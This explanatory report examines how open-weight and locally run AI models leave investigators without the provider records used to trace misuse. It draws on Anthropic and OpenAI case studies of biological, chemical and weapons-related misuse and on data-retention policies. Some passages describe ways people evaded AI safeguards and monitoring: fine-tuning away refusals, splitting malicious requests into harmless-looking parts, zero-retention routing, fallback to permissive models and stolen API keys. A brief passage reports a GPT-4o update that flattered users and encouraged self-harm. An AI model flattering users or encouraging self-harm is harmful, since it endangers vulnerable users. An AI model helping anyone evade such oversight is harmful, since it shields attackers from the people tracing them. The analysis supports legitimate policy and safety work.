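# Open-weight and locally run AI models as blind spots in misuse investigations

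## What open-weight models are and what a misuse investigation tries to establish

An open-weight AI model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and change. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private, and users reach the model only through a service. This difference matters to misuse investigators because a company that serves a model can store what people ask it and trace the account behind a suspicious request. Someone who runs a downloaded copy on a private computer can use it without dealing with any company.

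Suppose someone uses two computers to make the same request for help producing a toxic chemical. One is connected to the internet and sends the request to a company's chatbot. In a data centre, software checks the request for signs of danger, and the model answers or refuses. The company ordinarily keeps the request, the reply, the time and some technical details of the connection. It can link these records to the user's account, which includes an email address and perhaps a payment card. The company still has the records if the user loses the computer.

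When someone runs a downloaded open-weight model on an offline computer, the computer's own processor generates the response, and no company receives the request or the output. Neither the developer that trained the model nor the website that supplied the file learns that the exchange took place. If a record exists at all, it is on that computer, controlled by the person who typed the request.

Police and prosecutors already make heavy use of the chat records that AI companies keep. *How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations* (Levenson, 2026) describes a Florida affidavit that quotes a murder suspect's alleged questions to ChatGPT, along with earlier cases in California and Virginia. A cybersecurity lawyer told Levenson that suspects tend to ask blunt questions because they assume nobody else will read them.

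### Weights, services and local running

A model's parameters, usually called its weights, are numbers set during training, and a large model has billions of them. To run a language model, software converts the text so far into numbers and combines these with the weights through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It then picks a fragment, appends it, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This requires the file of weights, a program that does the arithmetic, and a machine with enough memory and speed, but no network connection.

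Hardware limits which open-weight models a person can run, and an ordinary laptop can handle only the smaller, weaker ones. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving and adapting the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect misuse of those models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. The framework also states that once developers release weights, they can no longer observe use, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, develops open-weight models itself and so has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

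The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, orders AI models from fully closed to fully open. The most closed models can't be used by anyone outside the company. Next are models that people reach through a chat application, or through a programming interface that lets other software send requests. Models with downloadable weights are more open, and the most open releases also include the training data and code. Only these last releases come close to "open source" in the usual sense, although newspapers use the phrase for nearly every downloadable model. For an investigator, the important distinction is whether the weights have left the company.

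A provider, meaning a company that runs a model on its own or rented computers and serves it to users, can offer open-weight models as well as closed ones. Somebody who uses DeepSeek's R1 through a company's website leaves that company a usage record, meaning the stored prompts, answers, times and technical data of the session. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, makes this exception for cloud-hosted models right after warning that a downloaded model comes with no logging. The blind spot comes from local running, which means running a downloaded model on hardware that the user controls. Open weights make local running possible, but many people who use open-weight models never do it. A closed model can also leave a thin record if its provider agrees to zero data retention, which means not keeping a customer's prompts and answers after processing them.

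A developer cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from the hosting site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. The download count does not show what anyone did with the model, an example of how little a developer learns about its users after a release.

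A model loses some of its safeguards when it leaves its provider. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Providers run others alongside the model, chiefly misuse classifiers, which automatically flag or block prompts and answers that look dangerous. Someone who downloads the weights does not get these classifiers. If a developer ships similar filters with the model, whoever runs it can trivially switch them off, as Casper and colleagues point out. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) quotes a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA for business customers, which acknowledges that provider safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable". The refusal training remains in the downloaded weights, but people can change the weights until the model stops refusing. They can then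 share the altered model with people who could not have made it themselves. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that one hosting site listed more than 8,000 models under a search term for such versions.

Many people have legitimate reasons to download these models, so finding one on a suspect's computer is not by itself a sign of bad intent. CBS News also reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified the forensic work as an attack and blocked it. Other users want to keep medical or legal data on the premises, or have no reliable internet connection.

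### The questions inside "attribution"

A provider's investigation usually begins with a suspicious conversation, which may never lead to an attack. It then follows the account trail, meaning the identity, payment, network and device data that link usage records to a person or group. Police more often begin with an attack or a body and work back to whoever was responsible. Both kinds of investigator call their work attribution, so the term covers two somewhat different tasks.

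In work on biological weapons, "attribution" has a settled meaning. Bidwell and Bhatt use it to mean "determining who is responsible and culpable" in *Use of Attribution and Forensic Science in Addressing Biological Weapon Threats*. Specialists in AI failures use the word differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), attribution means linking a model's bad behaviour to a cause, such as tampered training data. When AI may have played a part in an attack, "attribution" can refer to any of four questions: who carried out the attack, whether they used AI, which model they used, and whether the model gave them uplift, meaning that its help changed what they could do compared with what they could have done without it.

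An investigation can establish who carried out an attack without establishing whether AI helped. In a hypothetical case, a man releases a toxic chemical in a railway station. Cameras film him, his fingerprints are on the container, and he confesses to the release but will not discuss how he prepared for it. The police never find his computer. A neighbour thinks the man once mentioned running an AI model at home. A court could easily convict him on this evidence, but the neighbour's memory is the only evidence that he used AI, and nothing indicates which model it was or whether he could have managed without it.

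With a company's chatbot, the pattern can be almost the reverse. *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs* (Thubron, 2026) describes the trial of a man accused of starting what became the Pacific Palisades fire in Los Angeles. The prosecution had his ChatGPT logs, so the AI and the model were known, but the jury could not agree on whether he had started the fire. One juror said that the logs proved nothing. The jury split 10–2 in his favour, and the judge declared a mistrial.

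The record of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is more complete. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter's harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on chat logs that cover a year and more than 6,600 messages from the accused, who has pleaded not guilty. Over nearly three hours on the morning of the attack, he asked eight questions about firearms and eleven about mass shootings. About three minutes passed between his last question and the first shots. Few investigators will have better evidence of AI use, yet the value of the chatbot's help is still in dispute. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation on the theory that ChatGPT had given "significant advice", and OpenAI denies the allegations. Investigators can read what the chatbot told him, but they cannot learn from the logs what he would have done without it.

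This difficulty follows from the definition of uplift, which compares an attacker who had AI help with the same attacker without it, when only one of those cases ever happens. Researchers therefore compare groups of volunteers, giving some a model and others only the internet, and have both attempt the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, an essay on US policy options, cites one such trial, in which Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4 improved performance by a factor of 2.53. According to Bengio and colleagues, earlier trials had few participants and weaker models, and mostly found small effects or none. These results can help in deciding how cautiously to release a model, but they are averages across volunteers, and an investigator usually has to guess how skilled a particular attacker would have been without AI.

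### Why biological and chemical attacks are the hard case

Cyberattacks happen often enough for AI companies to publish regular reports on them, but Bengio and colleagues judge that these reports rarely allow confident attribution, because a change in the pattern of attacks may come from AI or from something unrelated. Biological and chemical attacks are rare, so there is hardly any pattern to study, and investigators have few earlier cases to learn from.

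When a disease breaks out, investigators may not know at first whether it spread naturally, came from a laboratory accident or was released deliberately. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) names the anthrax letters of 2001, Britain's foot-and-mouth outbreak of 2007 and the COVID-19 pandemic as events whose origins investigators have struggled to determine despite extensive efforts. According to a summary by Homeland Security News Wire, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US policy group, thinks that methods have improved since 2001 but that the country is still not fully ready to establish responsibility for the next attack. The questions about AI are additional to the question of who was responsible.

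Preparation takes time, and this matters more for the AI questions than for the others. At Florida State, the last prompt came minutes before the attack, so the relevant conversation was obvious. Someone making a weapon may take advice on many problems over months, from more than one model, and abandon most of it. By the time of the release, the exchange that mattered could no longer exist, or could be hard to find among hundreds of irrelevant ones.

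Bengio and colleagues list acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures among the obstacles that some experts think still hold novices back. Purchases and equipment can lead police to a person, but they seldom show where that person's knowledge came from. Researchers disagree about how much of the obstacle is practical skill. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the supposed need for hands-on experience, and cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work for a bomb. According to the same Homeland Security News Wire summary, however, SecureBio and RAND reviewed the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial and found that chatbots frequently gave the novices wrong advice. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, so this finding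 does not prove the sceptics about AI risk right. It does mean that proof of AI use is not proof of uplift, because an attacker might have succeeded in spite of the advice.

Neither view of how much practical skill matters makes the investigator's job easier. If laboratory skill matters most, a model's text explains little of the outcome. If written guidance is enough, a library might have been as useful as a model, and the finished weapon may look the same either way.

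The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* observes that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News attributes that discovery partly to Claude running on a closed system that the company oversees. If the same people had run a model on their own computers, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban, and no provider could have disclosed the misuse.

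This raises two questions. The first is how the missing provider record affects attribution, meaning which of the four answers an investigator loses and which can still be established from other evidence. The second is whether monitoring achieves what companies and governments claim. Banning a dangerous user may stop an attack, or it may only cause displacement, in which users blocked or banned by one service move to another model. How much the ban then achieves depends partly on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year, and *The Open-Weight Problem* puts it at roughly three months.

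## How an AI provider finds and investigates misuse

How providers use their records shows what an investigation loses when there are none. Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, has a threat-intelligence team that looks for serious misuse, works out who is behind it and publishes some of the results. OpenAI publishes similar case studies about its own models. Together, the two companies have described most of an investigation, from the first warning to the decision about calling the police. The table lists the stages in their usual order, although investigators often return to an earlier stage when they find something new.

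| Stage | What the provider does | Record it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software flags a prompt or an answer, or somebody sends a tip | The text of the exchange as it passes through the service |
| Human review | Trained staff read the conversation and its context | Stored prompts and answers |
| Linking accounts | Investigators look for other accounts run by the same people | The account trail |
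| Judging intent and uplift | Investigators ask what the user wanted and how much the model helped | The full history of sessions with their times, and outside knowledge of the user or institution |
| Ban | The company closes the accounts and watches for new ones | The account trail, which the company must keep after the ban |
| Sharing | The company tells other companies or the authorities | Extracts and identifying details that someone else can act on |

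### From the first flag to a ban

On Anthropic's more capable models, misuse classifiers block help with making chemical or biological weapons in real time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's assessment of the dangers of its own models, describes these classifiers as one of several protections. A block ends the user's exchange and can also prompt an investigation, because the company now has suspicious text and the account linked to it.

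Anthropic grants exemptions from its classifiers to customers who need them for legitimate work, after checking those customers by hand. One large life-sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions. As of February 2026, Anthropic relied on simpler protections for its weaker models, mainly refusal training, usage rules and user reports. It judged that these models could give an attacker little help even without safeguards.

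Providers can also find leads by using software to search stored conversations after they have ended. These searches can be more thorough than a live classifier because no user is waiting for an answer. Anthropic had planned to use them to find people who had got past its live classifiers, but by February 2026 it had lowered the work's priority because the results were not useful enough to act on. Users can report dangerous answers from within the product. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch criminal markets for stolen access credentials and for ways to defeat its safeguards.

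A long project gives a provider more chances to detect misuse. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and any of those requests could set off a classifier. The company admits that it may be wrong, since someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without asking again.

Users can also make each request look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who was building spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently on requests that looked harmless individually. An investigator who reads the sessions together is more likely to see what such a user is making, but only if the company has stored them.

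At OpenAI, software passes conversations that suggest a plan to hurt others to a small team of human reviewers trained in the company's rules, who can ban the user, Al-Sibai reported in Futurism. Reviewers of biological requests seldom find openly stated bad intent. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that nobody announces a wish to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way". Anthropic believes that users who state bad intent openly are usually amateurs. A more careful user's requests look like ordinary science until somebody compares them with the user's institution, location and other sessions.

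Investigators then look for other accounts belonging to the same people. In one of the September cases, Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russia-based team developing software for a swarm of attack drones. The team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, which fits Anthropic's judgement that these were freelancers with both civilian and military clients, not a state body. An investigator who had seen only the ninth account could easily have concluded otherwise. A single account can also have a dozen unrelated customers behind it if it belongs to a reseller, a business that sells on access to a model.

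To judge uplift, Anthropic looks at how far AI increased the speed, scale and depth of the harmful activity. This is harder than counting accounts because investigators have no comparison group. They have to work from what the user asked, what the model supplied and what the user already seemed able to do. The times of the messages can also help. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired one, and came back within hours to work out why the test had failed. Anthropic learned of the test from this request for help. It still describes its view of the group's wider programme as limited.

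The company can close the accounts at any point. In its weapons cases, Anthropic says it "disrupted" an operation when it has banned every account it could link to the people involved, but their project may continue. The Yemeni group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline without Claude. In another case, a consultant designed a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service with Claude's help, and the system kept running on local models after Anthropic banned him.

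Investigators at one company rarely see everything a user is doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI seldom stay on one platform and may use different models at different stages of their work. Companies therefore share information. When Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps whose operators used Claude for conversation and other developers' models for pictures and short replies, it told those developers. It could not do this in one of the September cases. A defence researcher in China, who used Claude to build software for choosing military targets, was also running a separate model on an internal network, where no other provider had an account to check.

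### A blocked grant application

Much biological research is dual use, meaning that the same work can help people make a vaccine or a more dangerous pathogen. Anthropic's biological cases therefore took more judgement than the case of a fake dating app. The September report describes five biological cases. Anthropic says it knows of no earlier case in which a private company published evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists' institutions and countries, and most of the scientific detail.

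The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of fever and severe pain. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. It can contribute to vaccines, but it can also make a virus more harmful. Because chikungunya already circulates in nature, doctors would struggle to distinguish a deliberate release from an ordinary outbreak.

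The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, but Anthropic kept investigating because of the content and because the application was inconsistent with the researchers' plans. The application suggested that they were civilians, yet they intended to do the work at a military research institute.

Investigators connected the request to an unofficial platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform disguised their location and sent their requests through a service with zero data retention, which hid the content from Anthropic. Anthropic says the blocked request would normally have gone through the platform too. This suggests investigators could read it only because it arrived by another route.

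Much of the remaining evidence came from the platform's developers, who were less careful than the scientists using it. The developers used Claude for their own programming through accounts outside the zero-retention service, and in those sessions they described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to being blocked. To keep these customers happy, they had added a fallback to a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic therefore learned a good deal about the scientists without having most of their conversations.

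At the end of the investigation, Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that had disguised the users' location, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new names, while the scientists were still reaching Claude through partner services.

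Anthropic learned more from the later activity than from the original request. The developer used Claude to write much of the code that redirected the platform's biology requests to other, more permissive models. Claude also helped edit documents from the chikungunya project, and Anthropic infers from these that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal.

Anthropic calls the first substitute "a competitor's model" and the later ones "more permissive", but it does not describe any of them as open-weight or say who was running them. The case is good evidence that users who are refused will look for another model, but it does not show that they moved to a model nobody could monitor. If the competitor was serving its own model, the refused requests may be in that company's records instead of Anthropic's.

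### Four more cases and a 30-day sweep

In the second case, a researcher was studying how avian influenza adapts to mammals. The researcher concealed being in a region that Anthropic does not serve, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about study design, data analysis and writing up results. Classifiers blocked the work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class. Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited and mainly clerical.

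Anthropic's volunteer trial gives a rough idea of the difference between models. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Opus 4 improved their scores by a factor of 2.53. According to the company's *Risk Report*, the weaker Sonnet 4 improved them by a factor of 1.70. These figures support the claim that confining someone to a weaker model reduces the help they get. They are only a loose guide to the influenza case, because the researcher was a specialist and Anthropic designed the trial around less expert users.

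This confinement can also make the investigator's work harder. In February 2026, Anthropic did not list live classifiers for some models, including Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. If that was still true in May, a user whom the classifiers had pushed onto those models would get less useful answers but also set off fewer automatic warnings.

Anthropic says that all the evidence in the influenza case points to a research plan in its very early phases, but it also presents the case as evidence of active laboratory programmes. Both may be true, since Anthropic thinks the group probably had physical access to virus samples. Without the messages, a virologist outside the company cannot judge how far the work had gone.

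In the third case, a reseller used a single account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Opus 5, a much more capable model than either of those in the influenza case. In about an hour, it drafted a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis and the statistical plan, on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. The classifiers did not block the work because the proposal focused on weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone who wanted to strengthen one.

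The classifiers also let through most of the work in the fourth and fifth cases, which Anthropic says was by design. They are meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these users were specialists working on new compounds. One compiled an atlas of animal venoms and built software for designing variants. Painkillers were among the stated aims, but the same software could have been used to design harmful compounds. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe them vaguely in quarterly progress reports.

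Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from a region it does not serve. Investigators could establish this from account records without determining the purpose of the research. A scientist in a supported country who asked for the same help would have broken no regional rule, so reviewers would have had to judge the request on the biology alone. The company concludes that classifiers cannot reliably identify intent in work like this, and that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users.

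Besides the five cases, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had "notable dual-use potential". Anthropic does not say how many did, and the five cases are little help in estimating the number because it picked them for other reasons. Still, the search is the closest thing in the report to a base rate, and it suggests that a provider looking for weapons research will mostly find ordinary scientific work. The search covered only state institutions, so it can't be used to estimate how many private individuals ask Claude about weapons.

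### Evidence that only the company can see

Anthropic says it does not assert that the scientists intended harm. Klein was also careful about the chikungunya research, telling Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Two outside experts who read the report before its release went further. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, called the findings examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought the findings supported concerns about bad actors covertly using AI to build pathogens. Neither gave Volz any evidence of intent beyond what Anthropic had, so the company's wording is safer to rely on.

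Anthropic also chose which cases to publish, and describes those in the report as its most notable and novel. It has an interest in the conclusions because the cases support its argument that safe access to advanced biological models requires vetted users and retained data. The accounts may still be true, but to check them an outsider would need the conversations and probably the names of the people involved. Anthropic has a decent reason to withhold the names, since exposure could harm working scientists who may have done nothing wrong.

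Anthropic knows from its records that these people used AI and which versions of Claude they used, but it knows less about who they were. In the torpedo-defence case, one of the weapons investigations in the same report, it banned the account but could not attribute the activity to a specific entity. Anthropic's staff also made the estimates of uplift, and in the biological cases there was no attack whose outcome could test them.

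### When a provider tells the police

A provider can ban a user without involving the authorities. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on ChatGPT users who had asked about poisons and biological weapons, and Pearl (2026) summarises its findings in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. OpenAI knew of hundreds of such users around the world in the summer of 2025, and it told the Journal that most of their questions concerned poisons. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges, and people familiar with the matter told the Journal that the specialists had judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

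OpenAI banned the users but, according to Pearl, the Journal found that it had not notified the authorities. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* attributes this finding to people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* also relays that OpenAI reported none of the incidents, and adds that the law did not require it to. According to Pearl, OpenAI said it sends such queries to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. If the unnamed sources are right, OpenAI decided that none of these users posed such a danger.

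It is hard to know whether that was a mistake. A crime novelist, a worried parent and a poisoner can all ask how a poison works, and the published accounts do not show how many of the users planned to hurt someone, or what happened to the users afterwards. A company that bans someone and tells nobody can no longer see what that person does, unless they return under an account it can recognise.

OpenAI had already faced this decision over a user who later became the prime suspect in a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI said that its automated system had detected the account, staff had reviewed it, and the company had banned it in June 2025. The reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for telling the police. According to The Decoder, about a dozen employees had discussed alerting the Canadian authorities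 before management decided against it. After the attack, a second account belonging to the suspect was discovered, which showed that the ban had not kept the user off the service.

Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that the company then promised to contact police sooner, even when a user has not specified a target or a time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* still sets the test as an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but allows reviewers to find one when the user has not discussed the target, means or timing. An imminence test suits a shooting better than a biological weapon. If Anthropic is right that such a weapon would take a non-expert months of work, the most useful time to alert the police would be early in the project, when an attack is not imminent and the evidence of intent is weak.

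Reporting everyone who asks an alarming question would also harm people. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law-journal article that considers a legal duty to report serious online threats, discusses OpenAI's concern that police would arrive at the homes of people who may have broken no law, and adds that such visits can escalate into serious harm. It recommends that experts screen conversations first, which would reduce the risk without removing it. It also accepts that a reporting law might not settle cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly imminent. According to IBTimes UK, companies in the United States currently have no general duty to report requests about biological weapons or poisons, and decide for themselves whether to do so.

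Police can also ask the provider for user data. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), the company gives user data to governments in response to valid legal process, such as a court order, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Investigators who use legal process need to know of an account worth asking about. They will usually have a suspect already, so the provider's records are more useful for building a case than for finding a suspect.

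Indian authorities arrested a doctor whom they accused of planning to attack crowded areas of major cities with a toxin. Officials recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history, according to the business magazine Inc., which relays a report by the Indian Express. Inc. does not report what the messages contained, whether the answers helped him, or whether officials obtained the history from OpenAI or from one of his own devices. If they read it on his phone or computer, similar evidence could also exist for a model running locally.

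## Which records exist when a model runs on a provider's, a rented or a private computer

If officials read the Indian doctor's questions on his own phone, any copy OpenAI still had was a backup. Many ways of using a model leave no such backup. Whether one exists depends less on the model than on who controls the computer running it and what records that party has agreed to keep.

Most use falls under one of five arrangements, although a single project may combine several.

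| Arrangement | Who can see the prompts | Who has identity, payment and network data | How long the data lasts | Who can ban the user or answer a court order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service with stored logs | The provider | The provider | Prompts last from about 30 days to several years, depending on the product and the user's settings | The provider |
| Closed service with zero data retention | The provider's software, while it processes the request; later only the customer, if it keeps copies | The provider, for the customer that signed the contract, who may not be the person typing | The provider keeps no prompts except some flagged material; account data lasts longer | The provider can ban the customer but has little text to give a court |
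| Open-weight model served by a hosting company | The host, but not the developer | The host | Each host sets its own period | The host |
| Open-weight model on rented servers | The user; the rental company does not normally look | The rental company | Prompts last until the user deletes them or gives up the server; billing records often last for years | The rental company can close the account and supply billing records, but seldom prompts |
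| Open-weight model on private hardware | Anyone with access to the machine | Nobody, for the use itself; a download site may have an older record | As long as the owner keeps it | Nobody can ban the user; a court has to go to the owner or the machine |

### Closed services with and without stored prompts

Providers that store prompts also delete them, sometimes within a month. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a 30-day limit for prompts and answers that pass through its programming interface, though the company can keep them longer to enforce its usage rules or comply with the law. Ordinary Claude chats fall under separate rules. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a chat that the user deletes disappears from the user's history at once and from the company's systems within 30 days. Under its October 2025 rules, Anthropic kept chats for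 up to five years if users let it train models on them.

Thirty days is short compared with the months someone might spend preparing a biological or chemical attack. If a chemist asks a worrying question through the programming interface in March and poisons somebody in September, the text may have been gone since April. It is more likely to survive if a classifier flagged it. A 2024 version of Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data?* allowed the company to keep flagged prompts from its consumer services for up to two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven. In the third year, an investigator could therefore have learned that a classifier had rated an exchange as dangerous but been unable to read it.

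Account records can also point to the wrong person. Software usually reaches a closed model with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the paying customer. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties and media organisations for a month, reaching the model only through stolen keys. The hacker's requests were mixed with those of the keys' real owners, so from the account data alone the attacks would have looked like the owners' work.

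What users type can sometimes correct misleading account data. Three Iranian propaganda operations used foreign phone numbers and disguised their location to reach Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in Iran. Their operators then told Claude their real locations, employers and jobs, which helped Anthropic name the state bodies behind the accounts.

Zero data retention removes this second kind of evidence. The provider still knows which customer signed the contract, how that customer pays and where the connections come from, but it can't read the requests later. Anthropic applies the arrangement only to its programming interface and to products that use a business customer's key, and it keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them. Anthropic's *API and data retention* also lists exceptions for flagged content and for legal holds, which are orders to preserve data for a legal case.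 A request can therefore still leave a record if it sets off a classifier, though one that looks harmless usually won't.

That is a serious gap in dual-use biology. Anthropic at first refused to offer zero data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most capable models. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* quotes the company's explanation that safeguards for these models need "a retained window of usage data", because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Customers who used the models through another company had to accept the same condition. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, blocks requests to either model from customers who have not agreed to share data with the model's provider, according to its guide *Data retention*.

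Businesses objected that they could not put sensitive information into models that kept it. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic began to back away from its data retention requirement in September. It plans a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers will keep the data on their own servers or with particular cloud companies. The company's documentation, which is recent enough to list Fable 5.2, still requires 30 days of retention for these models unless Anthropic expressly authorises something else. Outsiders cannot know how many customers have that authorisation.

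Leaving the data with the customer would work well enough if an employee misused an honest company's access, because the employer could hand over the record. It would help much less if the customer wanted to hide the requests, as the platform that served the chikungunya researchers did.

### Open-weight models on somebody else's computers

For an investigator, a company that hosts an open-weight model is much like the provider of a closed one, with two practical differences. First, several companies may host the same model, so a user banned by one can switch to another, and an investigator has to work out which host to ask. Second, the developer has less influence over what records hosts keep. Anthropic could make retention a condition of using Fable 5 through AWS, and AWS enforced it. An open-weight developer can put a similar condition in its licence, but it cannot cut off a host that ignores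 it, because the host already has the weights.

Even when investigators find the right host, it may not have run the model the customer asked for. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days. It says the requests went through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought they were using Kimi when they uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether one person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic makes a similar accusation against DeepSeek.

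If this account is right, the evidence about that customer was split between Anthropic, which had the text under a false account in the wrong country, and Moonshot, which would have held any record of who the customer was. Anthropic is describing its competitors, and nobody outside the companies can check the figures. But the possibility matters to investigators, because a suspect who sincerely tells the police that he used Kimi could be wrong about which model he used. The reverse also happens. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it called cheap access to Claude and passed its customers' requests to a different model.

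Intermediaries like these may keep their own records. Anthropic says resellers often save their customers' exchanges without permission and sell them to AI developers as training data. A copy of an important conversation could therefore exist at a company that neither the user nor the police have heard of.

A customer who rents a server copies the model's weights onto it and runs the model there. The rental company knows who paid, which machine they used, for how long, and which network addresses connected to it, but it does not normally look at what its customers run. Any prompts the software saves are on the rented machine, and the customer can delete them at any time. After the rental ends, the company usually erases the storage and rents it to someone else.

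Billing records survive because businesses need them for their accounts and taxes. They might show that a suspect rented eight powerful processors for 40 hours in May, which helps if other evidence suggests he was running a large model that month. On their own they prove little, since people rent the same machines to render films or train image classifiers. The Russia-based team that developed software for a drone swarm rented such a machine to train its own models. Anthropic knew what the machine was for because the team also used Claude, but the rental company would ordinarily have known only that somebody was paying for it.

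If the police learn of a rented server while it is still running, they can ask a court to make the hosting company preserve a copy of its storage, which may contain both the model's weights and the prompts. If they learn of it a few months later, they will probably get only the invoices.

### Why nobody can recall a downloaded copy

When a provider bans someone from a closed model, it stops processing that person's requests. A downloaded model is a file that can be run without contacting the developer or checking whether the user still has permission. Removing the file from a download site prevents new downloads there but does not affect existing copies.

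Tse and colleagues point out that a fix for a fault in an open-weight model works only if the people running the model install it. A hospital or a bank probably would, but somebody who downloaded the model because of the fault would keep the old version. A developer can also withdraw a licence, which would worry a company but is unlikely to stop a poisoner.

The site that supplies the weights can record which file somebody requested, when, and from which network address. It may also have an account name, because some developers ask users to log in and give contact details before they download. It has no record of whether the person ran the model, what they asked it, or how many copies they made. The number of downloads can be higher or lower than the number of users, because a business may download the same file repeatedly for its own servers, and a student may pass one copy to a whole class.

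Download records are therefore more useful for checking a suspicion than for starting an investigation. People and automated systems download gpt-oss-120b about 3 million times a month, or 100,000 times a day, which is too many for any police force to follow up. If the police already have a suspect, however, a single matching entry could show that a particular model reached his home on a particular date. A missing entry wouldn't prove that he didn't have the model, since he could have got the file from a friend.

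The file may also have changed since it left the developer. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution, in more than one country, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable for harm. One person might have altered the suspect's copy, another compressed it and a third posted it on another site. The suspect would then not appear in the original developer's download records.

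### How much memory a model needs

Whether somebody needs to rent a server depends mostly on memory. The computer stores each of a model's parameters as a number that takes up a certain number of bits, and there are eight bits in a byte. The memory for the weights is therefore roughly:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

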